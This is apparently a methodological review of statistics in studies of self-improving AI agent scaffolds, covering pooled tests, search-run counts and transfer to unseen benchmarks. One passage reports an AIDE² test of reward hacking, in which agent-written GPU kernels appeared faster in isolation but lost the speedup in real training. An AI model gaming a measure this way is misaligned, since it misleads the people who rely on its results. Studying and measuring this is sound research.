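| | Base model | Trained model | Gain (points) | 95% interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 439/731 | 474/731 | +4.8 | −0.2 to 9.7 | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | 35/113 | 49/113 | +12.4 | −0.2 to 24.4 | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 60/89 | 73/89 | +14.6 | 1.8 to 26.8 | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 1/74 | 8/66 | +10.8 | 2.5 to 20.8 | 0.010 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 0/66 | 5/66 | +7.6 | 0.6 to 16.5 | 0.029 |
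| SWE-Marathon | 1/20 | 5/20 | +20.0 | −3.2 to 42.3 | 0.089 |

The p-values come from Boschloo's exact test for two independent success rates. The test calculates the probability of a result at least this extreme for each success rate the two models might share, and takes the highest. This avoids the normal approximation, which is unreliable for counts such as 0 and 5. A paired test, which compares results task by task, would usually be more sensitive, but two of the baselines were public scores.

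Terminal-Bench 4 is a revision of Terminal-Bench 3, with eight tasks removed and 19 fixed, so Mehta and colleagues included only version 4 in the pooled test. This left five independent task sets, three of which came out after the researchers had collected the training data. On those three, the two models together solved 84 tasks on DeepSWE, 5 on Terminal-Bench 4 and 6 on SWE-Marathon. If the models were equally good, the trained model should account for about half of each total.

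| | Expected for trained model | Actual | Excess | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | 42 | 49 | 7 | 13.3 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| SWE-Marathon | 3 | 5 | 2 | 1.3 |
| Total | 47.5 | 59 | 11.5 | 15.8 |

If two models each attempt n tasks and solve m in total, the variance of the number solved by one model is m(2n − m)/(4(2n − 1)). The total excess is 11.5 tasks and its variance is 15.8, so the excess is 11.5/√15.8 = 2.9 standard deviations and p is 0.004. Over all five sets, p is 0.0007.

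The result also holds under other analysis choices. Leaving out both benchmarks with public baselines raises p to 0.02. For DeepSWE, the main result uses the base model's public score of 35 tasks. The base model solved only 30 in the researchers' own run, and using that score instead lowers p for the five sets to 0.0003. The researchers also report that eight of the trained model's 74 runs on Terminal-Bench 3 failed because of the scaffold, and that the gain there remains significant if those runs count as failures.

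A small pooled p-value means that the model probably improved on at least some of these benchmarks, but not that it improved on all of them or would improve on a new one. The pooled gain of 7.0 points describes a typical task in this collection, because the method weights benchmarks by size. SWE-Bench Pro has 731 of the 1,019 tasks, which pulls the pooled gain below the plain average of the five gains. That average is 11.9 points and describes a typical benchmark.

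There was also only one training run. In an earlier study, *Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) reported gains on all five outside benchmarks but declined to run a formal test across them. They explained that the benchmarks are correlated and that a single training run can't show how much such runs vary. Running a pooled test and declining to run one are both defensible, because the test is appropriate for a claim about one trained model on specific benchmarks but can't support a claim about the training method.

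When scaffolds have one paired run per task, researchers can pool the results by adding up the rescues and regressions from all the benchmarks, because McNemar's test is a special case of the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test in which every task is its own group. With several runs per task, they can use the permutation test described earlier and swap the labels task by task on every benchmark.

### What to expect on the next benchmark

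SWE-Marathon has the largest gain in the study, 20 points, but it is also the least certain, because it has only 20 tasks. A hierarchical model makes use of the other benchmarks to judge such a result. It assumes that the true gains vary around a common mean μ with standard deviation ω, and that each measured gain yᵢ differs from the true one by an error with standard deviation sᵢ. The estimate for benchmark i is then

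μ + [ω²/(ω² + sᵢ²)] × (yᵢ − μ).

Noisy gains move most of the way to the mean, while precise ones change little. The table shows this adjustment for the five task sets, using ω = 4 points and errors from the published intervals.

| | Measured gain | Standard error | Weight on own result | Adjusted gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | 4.8 | 2.5 | 0.71 | 6.0 |
| DeepSWE | 12.4 | 6.3 | 0.29 | 10.0 |
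| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 14.6 | 6.4 | 0.28 | 10.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 7.6 | 4.1 | 0.49 | 8.3 |
| SWE-Marathon | 20.0 | 11.6 | 0.11 | 10.2 |

The measured gains range from 5 to 20 points, while the adjusted gains range only from 6 to 11. The estimated mean μ is 9.0 points, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 14.7. The interval for the true gain on a new benchmark of the same kind is wider, from −0.7 to 18.7, because benchmarks differ. It includes zero, so we can't be sure of a gain on the next benchmark even if we are confident that the average gain is positive.

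The model's weak point is the value of ω, because five benchmarks are too few to measure how much benchmarks vary. A common estimator gives about 1 point for these data, but values of 10 or more are also compatible with them, so a study should show how its conclusions change with ω. The model also treats the benchmarks as a random sample from a larger population, which is doubtful when researchers choose them because they are popular or easy to run. Finally, pulling gains towards a common mean only makes sense if the gains are on a comparable scale, and percentage points may not be comparable when one benchmark starts at 0% and another at 67%.

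Adding a term for search runs lets the same model estimate τ as well, but only if the study has repeated the search.

### Many comparisons and a free choice of version

Researchers who test two versions of a scaffold with three models on four target benchmarks have 24 comparisons to choose from. If none of the changes had any effect and the tests were independent, the probability of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%.

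Holm's method gives the same protection against this as the Bonferroni correction but is less strict. It compares the smallest of m p-values with 0.05/m, the next with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. For the five independent task sets in the reinforcement-learning study, the smallest p-value is 0.028 and the first threshold is 0.01, so none of the individual gains is significant after correction. The pooled result is still strong because it is a single test that uses all the data. The study therefore provides good evidence of an overall improvement but much weaker evidence of improvement on any particular benchmark.

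Combined results should include losses, which can have stronger statistical support than the gains. *Automating the Design of Embodied Agent Architectures* (2026) reports seven pairings of a search method with an embodied agent, one that acts in a physical or simulated space. On held-out episodes, six pairings improved and one got worse. The search method ADAS lowered the success rate of the agent SmartWay from 27.7% to 18.7%, and this loss had the smallest p-value of the seven, 0.005. The largest gain was 6.6 points, with a p-value of 0.007. Both results just pass the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0071.

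Choosing a version after seeing its scores on the target benchmark causes the same selection bias as picking the highest scorer of 20 equally good candidates, even if the search never used that benchmark. In AIDE², a system that rewrites the code of an AI research agent, the agent from step 85 did best on two of four outside benchmarks and the agent from step 47 did best on the other two. Reporting only the higher score on each benchmark would give a set of results that neither agent achieved. Srikanth and colleagues report both agents' scores on all four benchmarks, so readers can see how the final version did on each.

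The best protection is to decide before testing which version, target benchmark and statistical test will count. The result on the main benchmark then needs no correction for testing the others too, and the others can show how widely the gain holds. The main benchmark should have enough tasks to detect a worthwhile gain. It shouldn't be one where the seed solves almost none of the tasks, because it then can't reveal regressions. Researchers should also write down beforehand the number of runs and how they will treat runs that don't finish.

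Mehta and colleagues did much of this in the reinforcement-learning study. They fixed the final checkpoint in advance, tuned no settings on the benchmarks and reported all six benchmarks they tried. They didn't choose a main benchmark, but the pooled test makes this less of a problem.

### How many search runs are enough

Few studies repeat the search. Zeng and colleagues surveyed 171 results from nine papers on evolving agents and found that only six averaged over more than one search run. None reported a variance estimate. The median lead of a new method over its strongest competitor was 3.4 points.

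If N search runs of each method produce scaffolds that each get M passes over the test tasks, detecting a difference of Δ between the methods with 80% power takes

N = 15.7 × (τ² + σ²/M)/Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation between passes. Zeng and colleagues used their measurements to calculate the number of runs per method:

| | Δ = 1.2, one pass each | Δ = 3.4, one pass each | Δ = 6.6, one pass each | Δ = 3.4, many passes each |
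|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpreadsheetBench | 33 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| OfficeQA | 75 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| ALFWorld | 152 | 19 | 6 | 9 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 181 | 23 | 6 | 3 |

The smallest numbers are too low, because the formula treats the variances as known. One run per method isn't enough to estimate τ. With three runs per method, a permutation test can't give a two-sided p-value below 0.10, because there are only 20 ways to divide six results into two groups of three, and the most extreme division and its mirror image account for 2 of them. Getting p below 0.05 takes at least four runs per method. Like the earlier run counts for SWE-bench Verified, these numbers apply only to the tasks tested.

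One search run on Terminal-Bench used about 43 million tokens, so 23 runs would need about a billion tokens for each method. Extra passes can often give the same precision with fewer tokens. If a search uses as many tokens as c passes, the most efficient number of passes per scaffold is (σ/τ)√c. With σ = 4, τ = 1.5 and c = 10, this is about eight. Detecting a difference of 3.4 points then takes 6 search runs per method instead of 25, and total token use falls by about 60%. Extra passes help much less when τ is large.

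Repeating a search costs far more for some systems than for others. At $7,000 per run, 23 repetitions of SICA's main search would cost about $161,000. SelfSearch's searches cost $4.03 each, so 23 of them would cost less than $100, and cost does not justify reporting only one.

A few studies have repeated their searches two or three times, which gives only a rough estimate of how much results vary between searches. With three runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. With two runs, its upper limit is 32 times the estimate. Scores from the second round of RRSI searches differed from those of the first by 1.8 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and by at most 0.6 on the other eight sets of tasks. Xia and colleagues conclude that the course of a search matters less than the choice of test tasks. The consistency is encouraging,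 but the nine differences come from only three pairs of searches.

*Forging More Tasks into Better Harnesses* (2026) found similarly little variation, with standard deviations of 0.27 to 0.98 points over three searches per condition. In *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026), the held-out scores of one method, Self-Harness, varied more, by 3.1 and 3.2 points in two settings. But the unevolved agent's scores also varied by 2.0 and 3.2 points without any search, so most of the variation may have been evaluation noise.

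Repeated search runs must also be independent. *AutoAssumption* (2026) warns that the spread across its repeated searches understates the real variation, because the language model's proposals had no random seed and the searches largely replayed the same moves. Searches that make similar edits don't necessarily improve the agent. In the experiments on embodied agents, three separate searches with ADAS on SmartWay shared 18 of 20 recorded edits, but the evolved agent from this pairing lost 9 points.

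### The ignition test

The most ambitious claim about search runs is that an improved agent becomes better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this with AIDE², which has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on machine-learning and programming tasks, and in the outer loop, another agent rewrites the inner agent's code. The original search used a human-engineered outer agent and had produced a better inner agent by step 47. In what they call the "ignition test", the researchers put this evolved agent in the outer loop and compared it with the human-engineered one. Both started from the same inner agent and ran three searches of 50 steps.

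The best inner agents averaged a final grade of 0.780 with the evolved agent in the outer loop and 0.782 with the human-engineered one. The evolved agent seemed to get close to its final level after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the human-engineered agent. Srikanth and colleagues rightly call both results inconclusive. They add that the evolved agent showed no obvious loss in its ability to improve other agents, but three runs can reliably detect only a large difference. With three runs in each group, a t-test needs a true difference of about three standard deviations to reach 80% power.

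If we assume that final grades have a standard deviation of 0.01 between searches, detecting a true difference of 0.01 would take about 16 searches with each outer-loop agent. Detecting a difference of 0.005 would take about 63 with each, and detecting 0.002, the gap in the observed averages, would take about 390. The original 100-version search took eight days. At that pace, the 32 searches needed to detect a difference of 0.01 would take about 128 days of running time, although they could run in parallel.

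The search selects on the same score that serves as the final grade, so that score can't show which outer-loop agent produces gains that transfer. To find out, the researchers would have to test the final agent from every search on outside benchmarks. They tested only agents from one main search, which had accepted seven rewrites, so the transfer results describe a single search run. Two further complete searches accepted only two and four rewrites.

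## What tests on unseen benchmarks have found

Tests on unseen benchmarks go back to the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. Its developers froze coding agents that their search had evolved, ran them on other benchmarks and with other models, and reported that they still beat the original agent. *Hyperagents* later applied the same kind of test to the program that writes the edits. That program transferred to a new domain, although the frozen agents did not. Most later studies follow the Darwin Gödel Machine's design, and their results range from solving a few extra tasks to nearly tripling the original agent's score.

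### One search and four outside benchmarks

AIDE², the system behind the ignition test, has one of the best-documented searches. Its inner agent drafts solutions to a task, repairs those that crash and refines promising ones until it has spent a fixed budget on tokens and computing.

AIDE² grades each inner agent by its average score on tasks from three families: training machine-learning models, solving contest-style optimization problems and improving other agents' scaffolds. It uses this grade to decide which agent to keep. On each task, the inner agent receives a public score, but only a private score on held-out data counts towards the grade. This separation affected selection, because about a quarter of the graded rewrites that AIDE² rejected had beaten the current best agent on the public score.

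The main search produced 100 versions, including the seed. It accepted seven rewrites, at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. The human-engineered agent scored 0.749. Each accepted rewrite added about 0.011 on average. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as within the noise, so one or two of the seven gains may be due to chance. The final grade is also the best of about a hundred, so the outside benchmarks are better evidence.

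Those benchmarks cover different kinds of work. ALE-Bench consists of long optimization problems from programming contests, and MLE-Bench consists of machine-learning competitions. In FML-Bench, agents improve research code on topics such as privacy and causality. In the test based on WeatherBench 2, the agent rewrites the core of a physics-based forecasting model, and the score measures how much the forecasts improve. The table compares the final agent, from step 85, with the seed. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors and allow for the small number of repetitions.

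| | Tasks × runs | Seed | Step 85 | Gain (95% interval) | Human-engineered agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (contest rating) | 10 × 10 | 1,536 | 1,790 | +254 (178 to 330) | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (percentile, 0–1) | 22 × 3 | 0.678 | 0.722 | +0.044 (0.005 to 0.083) | 0.708 |
| FML-Bench (improvement, %) | 18 × 3 | 15.0 | 19.9 | +4.9 (0.9 to 8.9) | 19.6 |
| WeatherBench 2 (skill gain) | 1 × 3 | 0.262 | 0.793 | +0.53 (−0.35 to 1.41) | 0.404 |

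The gain on ALE-Bench is by far the most certain. The gains on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench are smaller but probably real for the tasks tested. The standard errors seem to measure only the variation between repeated runs, so the intervals leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which could be considerable with 10 to 22 tasks.

Srikanth and colleagues call only WeatherBench 2 out-of-distribution, and it has a single task. Its interval is wide because the seed's three runs had very different results. The individual runs are more informative. The agents from steps 47 and 85 made the same family of changes to the model's numerical methods in all six runs, whereas the seed found a comparable solution in at most one of three. If we count one success for the seed, there were seven successes and two failures, and both failures would fall among the seed's runs by chance one time in twelve.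 This is suggestive evidence that the evolved agents are better at this problem. Many more runs on the same task could settle that question, but they would provide little evidence about other scientific software.

Two features of the tests strengthen the AIDE² result. On ALE-Bench, MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, every agent had the same limit on cost per run, so the evolved agents could not win by spending more. The FML-Bench and WeatherBench 2 tests also changed both the model and the benchmark, which usually makes transfer harder. The search used only Gemini 3 Flash for its inner agents, while the FML-Bench test used GPT-5.4 and the WeatherBench 2 test used Gemini 3.1 Pro.

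The evolved agent's results are less impressive against the human-engineered agent, which Weco AI, the company behind AIDE², developed over two years. The evolved agent "matches or exceeds" it on all four benchmarks but is clearly ahead only on ALE-Bench, where the human-engineered agent scored slightly lower than the seed. On FML-Bench, the evolved agent's lead is 0.3 points, with a standard error of 1.5.

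A fifth test looked at reward hacking, meaning a gain on the measure but not on the goal. Agents had to speed up kernels, which are small programs for graphics processors, and saw how fast each kernel ran in isolation. Srikanth and colleagues then inserted the kernels into training runs for real models. They counted a kernel as reward hacking if it ran more than 2% faster in isolation but lost over half of that speedup in training or crashed there. The share fell from 55% with the seed (21 of 38 combinations of kernel and training run) to 32% with the final agent (12 of 38). If the combinations were independent, the interval for the fall would be about 2 to 45 percentage points. Some kernels probably appear in several combinations, so the true uncertainty is larger.

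### From short exercises to whole repositories

*Mendel Gödel Machine* tests transfer between more dissimilar kinds of programming tasks. The search ran on 60 tasks from Polyglot, a set of self-contained exercises in six programming languages, and the tests used bug reports and feature requests from large repositories.

The system, MGM for short, builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which keeps a family tree of agents and edits promising ones. HGM shows the editing model one failed attempt at a time. MGM can also show it one agent's attempts at several tasks, or attempts at the same task by two agents from different branches. A weakness that recurs across tasks is more likely to come from the scaffold than from any one task. Both methods started from the same seed and had the same budget of 200 task attempts, all with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. On Polyglot, HGM raised the score from 50.8% to 77.9%,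 and MGM raised it to 93.2%.

The frozen scaffolds then attempted 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and 60 from SWE-bench Multilingual. The appendix lists all 120 tasks, so the percentages convert directly:

| Tasks solved | Seed | HGM | MGM | MGM's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro (60) | 10 | 8 | 16 | +6 (+10.0 points) |
| SWE-bench Multilingual (60) | 25 | 26 | 33 | +8 (+13.3 points) |

The paper doesn't report the number of rescues (tasks only the new scaffold solved) and regressions (tasks only the seed solved), which a paired test would need. If 20% of tasks on each benchmark changed outcome, the six extra tasks solved on SWE-bench Pro would come from nine rescues and three regressions (p = 0.15), and the eight on SWE-bench Multilingual from ten rescues and two regressions (p = 0.04). For both benchmarks together, p would be about 0.007. An unlucky run by the seed probably doesn't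 explain the gains, because HGM's scaffold was compared with the same seed scores and gained almost nothing.

This is reasonable evidence that one particular scaffold improved on repository work. It is weaker evidence that MGM's way of editing produces more general scaffolds than HGM's, because the comparison used only one transferred scaffold from each method. Cost limited the number of independent searches, according to the paper. Also, 15 of the 60 tasks in the SWE-bench Pro sample came from one repository, the email client Tutanota. An edit that suited that codebase could account for much of a six-task gain.

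The paper also reports that MGM's scaffold solved 210 of all 225 Polyglot tasks. About 154 of these must be among the 165 tasks not used in the search, a success rate of 93%, the same as on the search tasks. We can't calculate a gain without a seed score for those 165 tasks, but the scaffold clearly hadn't just memorized answers to the 60 search tasks. The improvement carried over almost completely to new exercises, while the gain on repository tasks was about a quarter to a third of the 42 points gained on Polyglot.

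Wu, Ren and colleagues built a pool of 2,000 tasks for their system, ModularRSI, to use during search. The pool shares nothing with the benchmarks used for testing. ModularRSI divides the scaffold into five parts: the agent's main loop, observation handling, tool use, context management and the decision that a task is complete. It compares successful and failed attempts to find a recurring weakness, edits the responsible part and keeps the edit only if it passes a validation check.

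On Terminal-Bench 2.0, the score rose from 47.57% to 52.43%. These percentages fit three passes over 89 tasks, with successes rising from 127 to 140 in 267 attempts, or about four more tasks per pass. With the variances assumed in the earlier 89-task example, the interval for the gain runs from about −1 to +11 percentage points. Wu and colleagues also report that the improvements transfer consistently to unseen domains and other models. Their design is cleaner than most because no Terminal-Bench task can influence the scaffold through the search, but 89 tasks are too few to confirm a gain of 5 points.

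### Secure code and very small test sets

Yu, Miculicich and colleagues (2026), in *Harmony Harness*, evolved scaffolds for code that has to work and also resist attack. A solution counts as a success only if it passes the functional tests and blocks a known exploit. A search that looks only at functional tests might remove a slow security check, so their system, also called Harmony Harness, keeps several scaffolds with different priorities. For priorities λ, it ranks a scaffold H by

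g(H) = the larger of λ₁(z₁ − f₁(H)) and λ₂(z₂ − f₂(H)),

where f₁ and f₂ are the success rates on function and security, and z₁ and z₂ are the best rates found so far. Lower is better. Suppose the best rates are 75% and 90%, and a scaffold scores 70% and 60%. With equal priorities, its shortfalls are 0.025 and 0.15, so g is 0.15. A further gain in function would not change g at all, and only better security can reduce it.

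Harmony Harness also labels each edit as general or specific to one benchmark, and carries only the general edits over to a new benchmark. A transfer test therefore measures only part of the evolved scaffold, selected by a rule fixed in advance.

The search used 30 tasks from SecRepoBench and, separately, 28 from BaxBench. Each benchmark also supplied two held-out sets of the same size, one similar to the search tasks and one deliberately different. On SecRepoBench, the different set contains types of crash that the search never saw. Yu and colleagues report how much of each method's security gain survived on the different set, as a percentage. Converted into tasks, the results are:

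| Extra tasks secure | SecRepoBench, search (30) | SecRepoBench, different (30) | BaxBench, search (28) | BaxBench, different (28) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-Harness, function only | +1 | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Meta-Harness, security only | +4 | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| Meta-Harness, both | +5 | +1 | +4 | +1 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, combined score | +6 | 0 | +3 | +1 |
| Harmony Harness | +11 | +6 | +6 | +3 |

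One of the published percentages is −197%, because a gain of one task became a loss of two. The Darwin Gödel Machine "retained" 0% on one benchmark and 34% on the other, a difference of a single task. Yu and colleagues describe the figures as means over three runs, but every figure corresponds to a whole number of tasks, as does every score in their comparison of nine search strategies. So these results may come from single runs, as may TransHarness's Terminal-Bench scores.

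Harmony Harness's held-out gain, however, is too large to be explained by noise. Across SecRepoBench's two held-out sets, the seed scaffold produced working and secure solutions for 26 of 60 tasks, and the evolved scaffold did so for 46. This is a gain of 33 percentage points, with an interval of 17 to 50 even when the results are not paired by task.

The test on unseen benchmarks ran each scaffold on the other benchmark's search tasks. Harmony Harness solved 16 of the 28 BaxBench tasks, four more than the seed, and 21 of the 30 SecRepoBench tasks, seven more. Meta-Harness solved one fewer than the seed on BaxBench and three fewer on SecRepoBench. Yu and colleagues conclude that Meta-Harness "transfers poorly in both directions", but losses this small are compatible with no change. The evidence for Harmony Harness's combined gain of 11 tasks in 58 is stronger, with an unpaired interval from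 1 to 37 percentage points.

Their largest transfer test used CWEval, which has 357 test instances in five programming languages. In each instance, the agent writes a single function from a description. The scaffold evolved on BaxBench raised the share of answers that were both working and secure by 14.3 percentage points, or about 51 instances. The confidence interval for this gain would exclude zero even if only a third of the instances were independent. The share rose in all five languages, including C and C++, which BaxBench doesn't cover.

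On CWEval, security rose by 15.5 points while functional success fell by 2.0, so the scaffold made many answers safer but broke a few that worked. The evolved scaffold plans separate steps for building, checking and auditing the code, which probably cost more to run than the simple seed agent. A seed agent with the same budget per task might close part of the gap.

### Five unseen benchmarks and one large gain

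*Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* has the widest set of target benchmarks among these studies. The scaffold starts as a 49-line program with one tool, which runs shell commands. In each of five rounds, the agent attempts 60 new tasks, 12 from each of five benchmarks, then reads the records and edits its own scaffold. A new version has to run without errors, but no test checks whether it scores higher. The program grew to 430 lines with GPT-5.6 Sol.

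The experiment repeated this search three times with GPT-5.6 Sol. On held-out tasks from the five source benchmarks, the three scaffolds gained an average of 4.95 points (interval 1.5 to 8.6), and their scores had a standard deviation of only 0.38 points. On five benchmarks that the search had never used, the scaffold from the first search gained an average of 12.47 points (interval 8.6 to 16.3) and came within 0.3 points of Codex.

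| Unseen benchmark | Seed | Evolved | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepSWE | 62.3 | 67.9 | +5.7 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 34.0 | 90.0 | +56.0 |
| APEX-Agents | 49.6 | 50.2 | +0.6 |
| Claw-Eval | 68.5 | 68.6 | +0.1 |

BrowseComp-Plus accounts for 90% of the average gain. The average gain on the other four benchmarks is 1.58 points, and the interval the paper reports for it includes zero. The gain on DeepSWE equals three more solved tasks in every 53.

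On BrowseComp-Plus, evolution fixed a serious defect in the seed scaffold but made no other visible difference. The agent searches a large collection of documents with shell commands, and a broad search can print tens of millions of characters. The seed passed all of this output to the model, exceeded the model's input limit and aborted on 65 tasks. The evolved scaffold cuts off long outputs and solved 57 of those 65. The scores fit a set of 100 tasks, so the seed must have solved 34 of the other 35 tasks and the evolved scaffold 33.

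This is real transfer, because cutting off long outputs solved a problem in the search tasks that was much more common in a benchmark the search had never seen. But the gain depends on how often a benchmark triggers that problem. The published interval treats the five benchmarks as fixed. If we instead treat them as a sample of the benchmarks one might try, the interval for the mean gain runs from −18 to +43 points. The median gain, 0.6 points, is a better guide to the gain on the next benchmark than the mean is.

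### Losses and results close to zero

The same study contains one of the clearest losses in this literature. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model, the evolved scaffold scored 9.2 points below its seed on held-out tasks from the source benchmarks (interval −13.8 to −4.8). The model had added a routine that deletes old messages when a conversation gets long. In tasks with a simulated user, the routine could delete the user's requests, and the agent then kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. The model mistook the longer runs for useless repetition and made the routine delete more.

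The study tested only a GPT-5.6 Sol scaffold on unseen benchmarks, so the average transfer gain comes from a search that had already succeeded on held-out source tasks. A fair estimate for the method across models would have to include Luna's scaffold, which probably would have done badly on interactive tasks in any benchmark.

Adapting a scaffold to a new benchmark can also undo earlier gains. After two more rounds of search, mostly on Claw-Eval tasks, the GPT-5.6 Sol scaffold gained 2.5 points on that benchmark's held-out tasks overall and 10.4 points on those with images or video, but its average on the five original benchmarks fell by 2.7 points. On GAIA2, a benchmark of assistant tasks in simulated apps, its score fell from 47 to 38 because a new rule made one category of tasks impossible to complete. The search had included some old tasks to prevent such losses, but in the last round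 none came from that category.

Studies that compare several existing methods have reported less favourable results than studies that introduce a new one. In *EvoAgentBench*, no automatic method improved the agent in every setting. In *SelfImprove-Bench*, transfer between games depended on the direction. The sixteen agents in *Beneath the Surface* showed no average gain on new benchmarks. Wang and colleagues' test of harness evolution was inconclusive even though it used unseen tasks from the source benchmark, where a gain should be easier to find than on another benchmark.

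### The same scaffold with another model

Transfer between models looks more reliable, but most of the tests reuse tasks from the search. MGM evolved a scaffold on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which raised the number solved from 41 to 47. On the same 60 tasks, the scaffold raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 30 to 40 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from 27 to 45. The DeepSeek gains are larger partly because the seed scaffold suited those models badly, since V4-Pro is the stronger of the two but solved fewer tasks with it. The paper's figures for this search are inconsistent: its tables give 78.3% for the evolved scaffold with Qwen, and a passage in the appendix gives 61.7%. AIDE² is a better test because it changed the model on benchmarks that weren't used in the search. Srikanth and colleagues compared the seed and the final agent with Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable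 5, using a larger budget of $20 per run. On ALE-Bench the final agent scored higher with all three models, and with Gemini 3 Flash it reached 1,858, compared with 1,796 for the seed with the much stronger Fable 5. On MLE-Bench the gains were smaller, and with Fable 5 the two agents were within one standard error. But 48 of the seed's 300 runs on ALE-Bench ended early because its prompts outgrew the model's context window, so part of the final agent's advantage comes from fixing a defect in the seed. Changing the model can also cause this defect, as when BCO's scaffold overflowed the context window of a new model that wrote longer notes.

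### Reading the results together

The table lists the tests on unseen benchmarks. Gains are in percentage points unless another unit is given. The intervals for MGM and Harmony Harness are probably too wide because they treat the outcomes of the seed and evolved scaffolds as unpaired.

| Search | Unseen benchmark | Tasks | Gain | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE² | ALE-Bench | 10 | +254 rating points | 178 to 330 |
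| AIDE² | MLE-Bench | 22 | +4.4 (percentile) | 0.5 to 8.3 |
| AIDE² | FML-Bench | 18 | +4.9 | 0.9 to 8.9 |
| AIDE² | WeatherBench 2 | 1 | +0.53 (skill gain) | −0.35 to 1.41 |
| MGM, on Polyglot | SWE-bench Pro | 60 | +10.0 | −5 to 25 |
| MGM, on Polyglot | SWE-bench Multilingual | 60 | +13.3 | −4 to 31 |
| ModularRSI, on its own pool | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | +4.9 | −1 to 11 |
| Harmony Harness, on SecRepoBench | BaxBench | 28 | +14.3 | −12 to 40 |
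| Harmony Harness, on BaxBench | SecRepoBench | 30 | +23.3 | −1 to 48 |
| Harmony Harness, on BaxBench | CWEval | 357 | +14.3 | 7 to 22 |
| Multi-task search | BrowseComp-Plus | 100 | +56.0 | 45 to 67 |
| Multi-task search | Four others, average | – | +1.6 | includes zero |

Counting the last four benchmarks separately, the table covers 15 tests, with 14 gains and one tie. In all 15, researchers were testing their own method. The same papers also tested rival scaffolds on unseen benchmarks, and one of four scores rose. HGM gained a task on SWE-bench Multilingual but lost two on SWE-bench Pro, and Meta-Harness scored lower on both of its benchmarks. In *Beneath the Surface*, which compared four existing methods, 7 of 16 transfers showed a gain. TransHarness also reports gains for its own method, in all twelve configurations, and a loss for Meta-Harness.

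There are innocent reasons for this. Researchers know how to run their own system, and a new method may be better than the ones it improves on. But researchers also tend to keep adjusting their own method until it works, while trying a rival method only once, with standard settings. A group whose scaffold fails on the outside benchmarks may not publish, or may leave that test out of the paper.

Selective publication could explain some reported gains. Suppose a scaffold has no effect, and 20% of 60 tasks change outcome between single runs. The measured gain then has a standard deviation of 5.8 points. If researchers published only positive results, the published gains from such scaffolds would average 4.6 points. A gain like ModularRSI's is about what selective publication would produce on 60 tasks, but it can't plausibly explain the gains on ALE-Bench, CWEval or BrowseComp-Plus.

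So frozen scaffolds can outperform their seeds on benchmarks that the search never used, sometimes by a lot. Two of the largest gains came from seeds with obvious room for improvement. The multi-task seed had no limit on the length of command output, and AIDE²'s seed was a pared-down version of an older agent that added its full history to every prompt. Where the seed already worked, as on SWE-bench Verified with GPT-5.6 Sol, the gain was often close to zero. Someone who already uses a mature scaffold will probably gain less than the table's averages.

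The results are much weaker evidence of how a typical search would turn out. The 15 tests cover only about half a dozen searches, because several tests used the same scaffold. The multi-task study ran three searches with GPT-5.6 Sol but tested only one of the resulting scaffolds on unseen benchmarks, and AIDE² didn't test the scaffolds from its two additional searches on any. Running the four untested scaffolds on the same benchmarks would require no new search and would provide a first direct measurement of how much transfer varies from one search to the next.

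## Claims about why a scaffold transfers

The gain on BrowseComp-Plus was easy to explain, because the evolved scaffold cut off the long outputs that had made the seed abort. Most transfer gains are harder to trace. Researchers often credit general principles that the search has found, such as rechecking the requirements before finishing, but the same rise in score could have other causes:

- The evolved scaffold works longer on each task or retries more often.
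- Its prompts are shorter, so the same budget pays for more steps.
- It repairs a fault in the grading.
- One of the two scaffolds had a lucky or unlucky pass.

The gain to expect from a scaffold on another benchmark depends on what caused the original gain. Extra retries might help almost anywhere, but a user can add them without running a self-improvement search. Shorter prompts help most when long histories use up the budget. A gain due to luck doesn't carry over, and a repaired grader helps only on the benchmark that had the fault.

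### Adding parts, removing them and replacing them

Researchers can test whether a component causes a gain by removing it from the evolved scaffold or adding it alone to the seed. They can also replace it with a generic reminder of the same length to test whether its specific content matters, since any extra text may make an agent work longer or check more. All versions need the same budget per task, and to support a claim about transfer, researchers need to run them on the target benchmark.

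Wang and colleagues did part of this in *Beneath the Surface*. They took eight of their sixteen evolved agents and isolated two groups of related changes, such as a new way of displaying tool output and a new set of instructions. They added each group alone to the seed and ran every version eight times per task. As a control, they gave the seed a short reminder to do things like inspect its tools and verify results. The table shows Avg@8 in percent.

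| | Seed | Seed + reminder | Seed + part A | Seed + part B | Whole evolved agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking, MiniSWE, AHE | 27.4 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Banking, MiniSWE, Hyperagents | 27.4 | 27.8 | 34.4 | 32.0 | 32.6 |
| Banking, Codex, AHE | 30.3 | 28.6 | 29.6 | 34.8 | 36.2 |
| Banking, Codex, Hyperagents | 30.3 | 28.6 | 37.2 | 36.5 | 36.9 |
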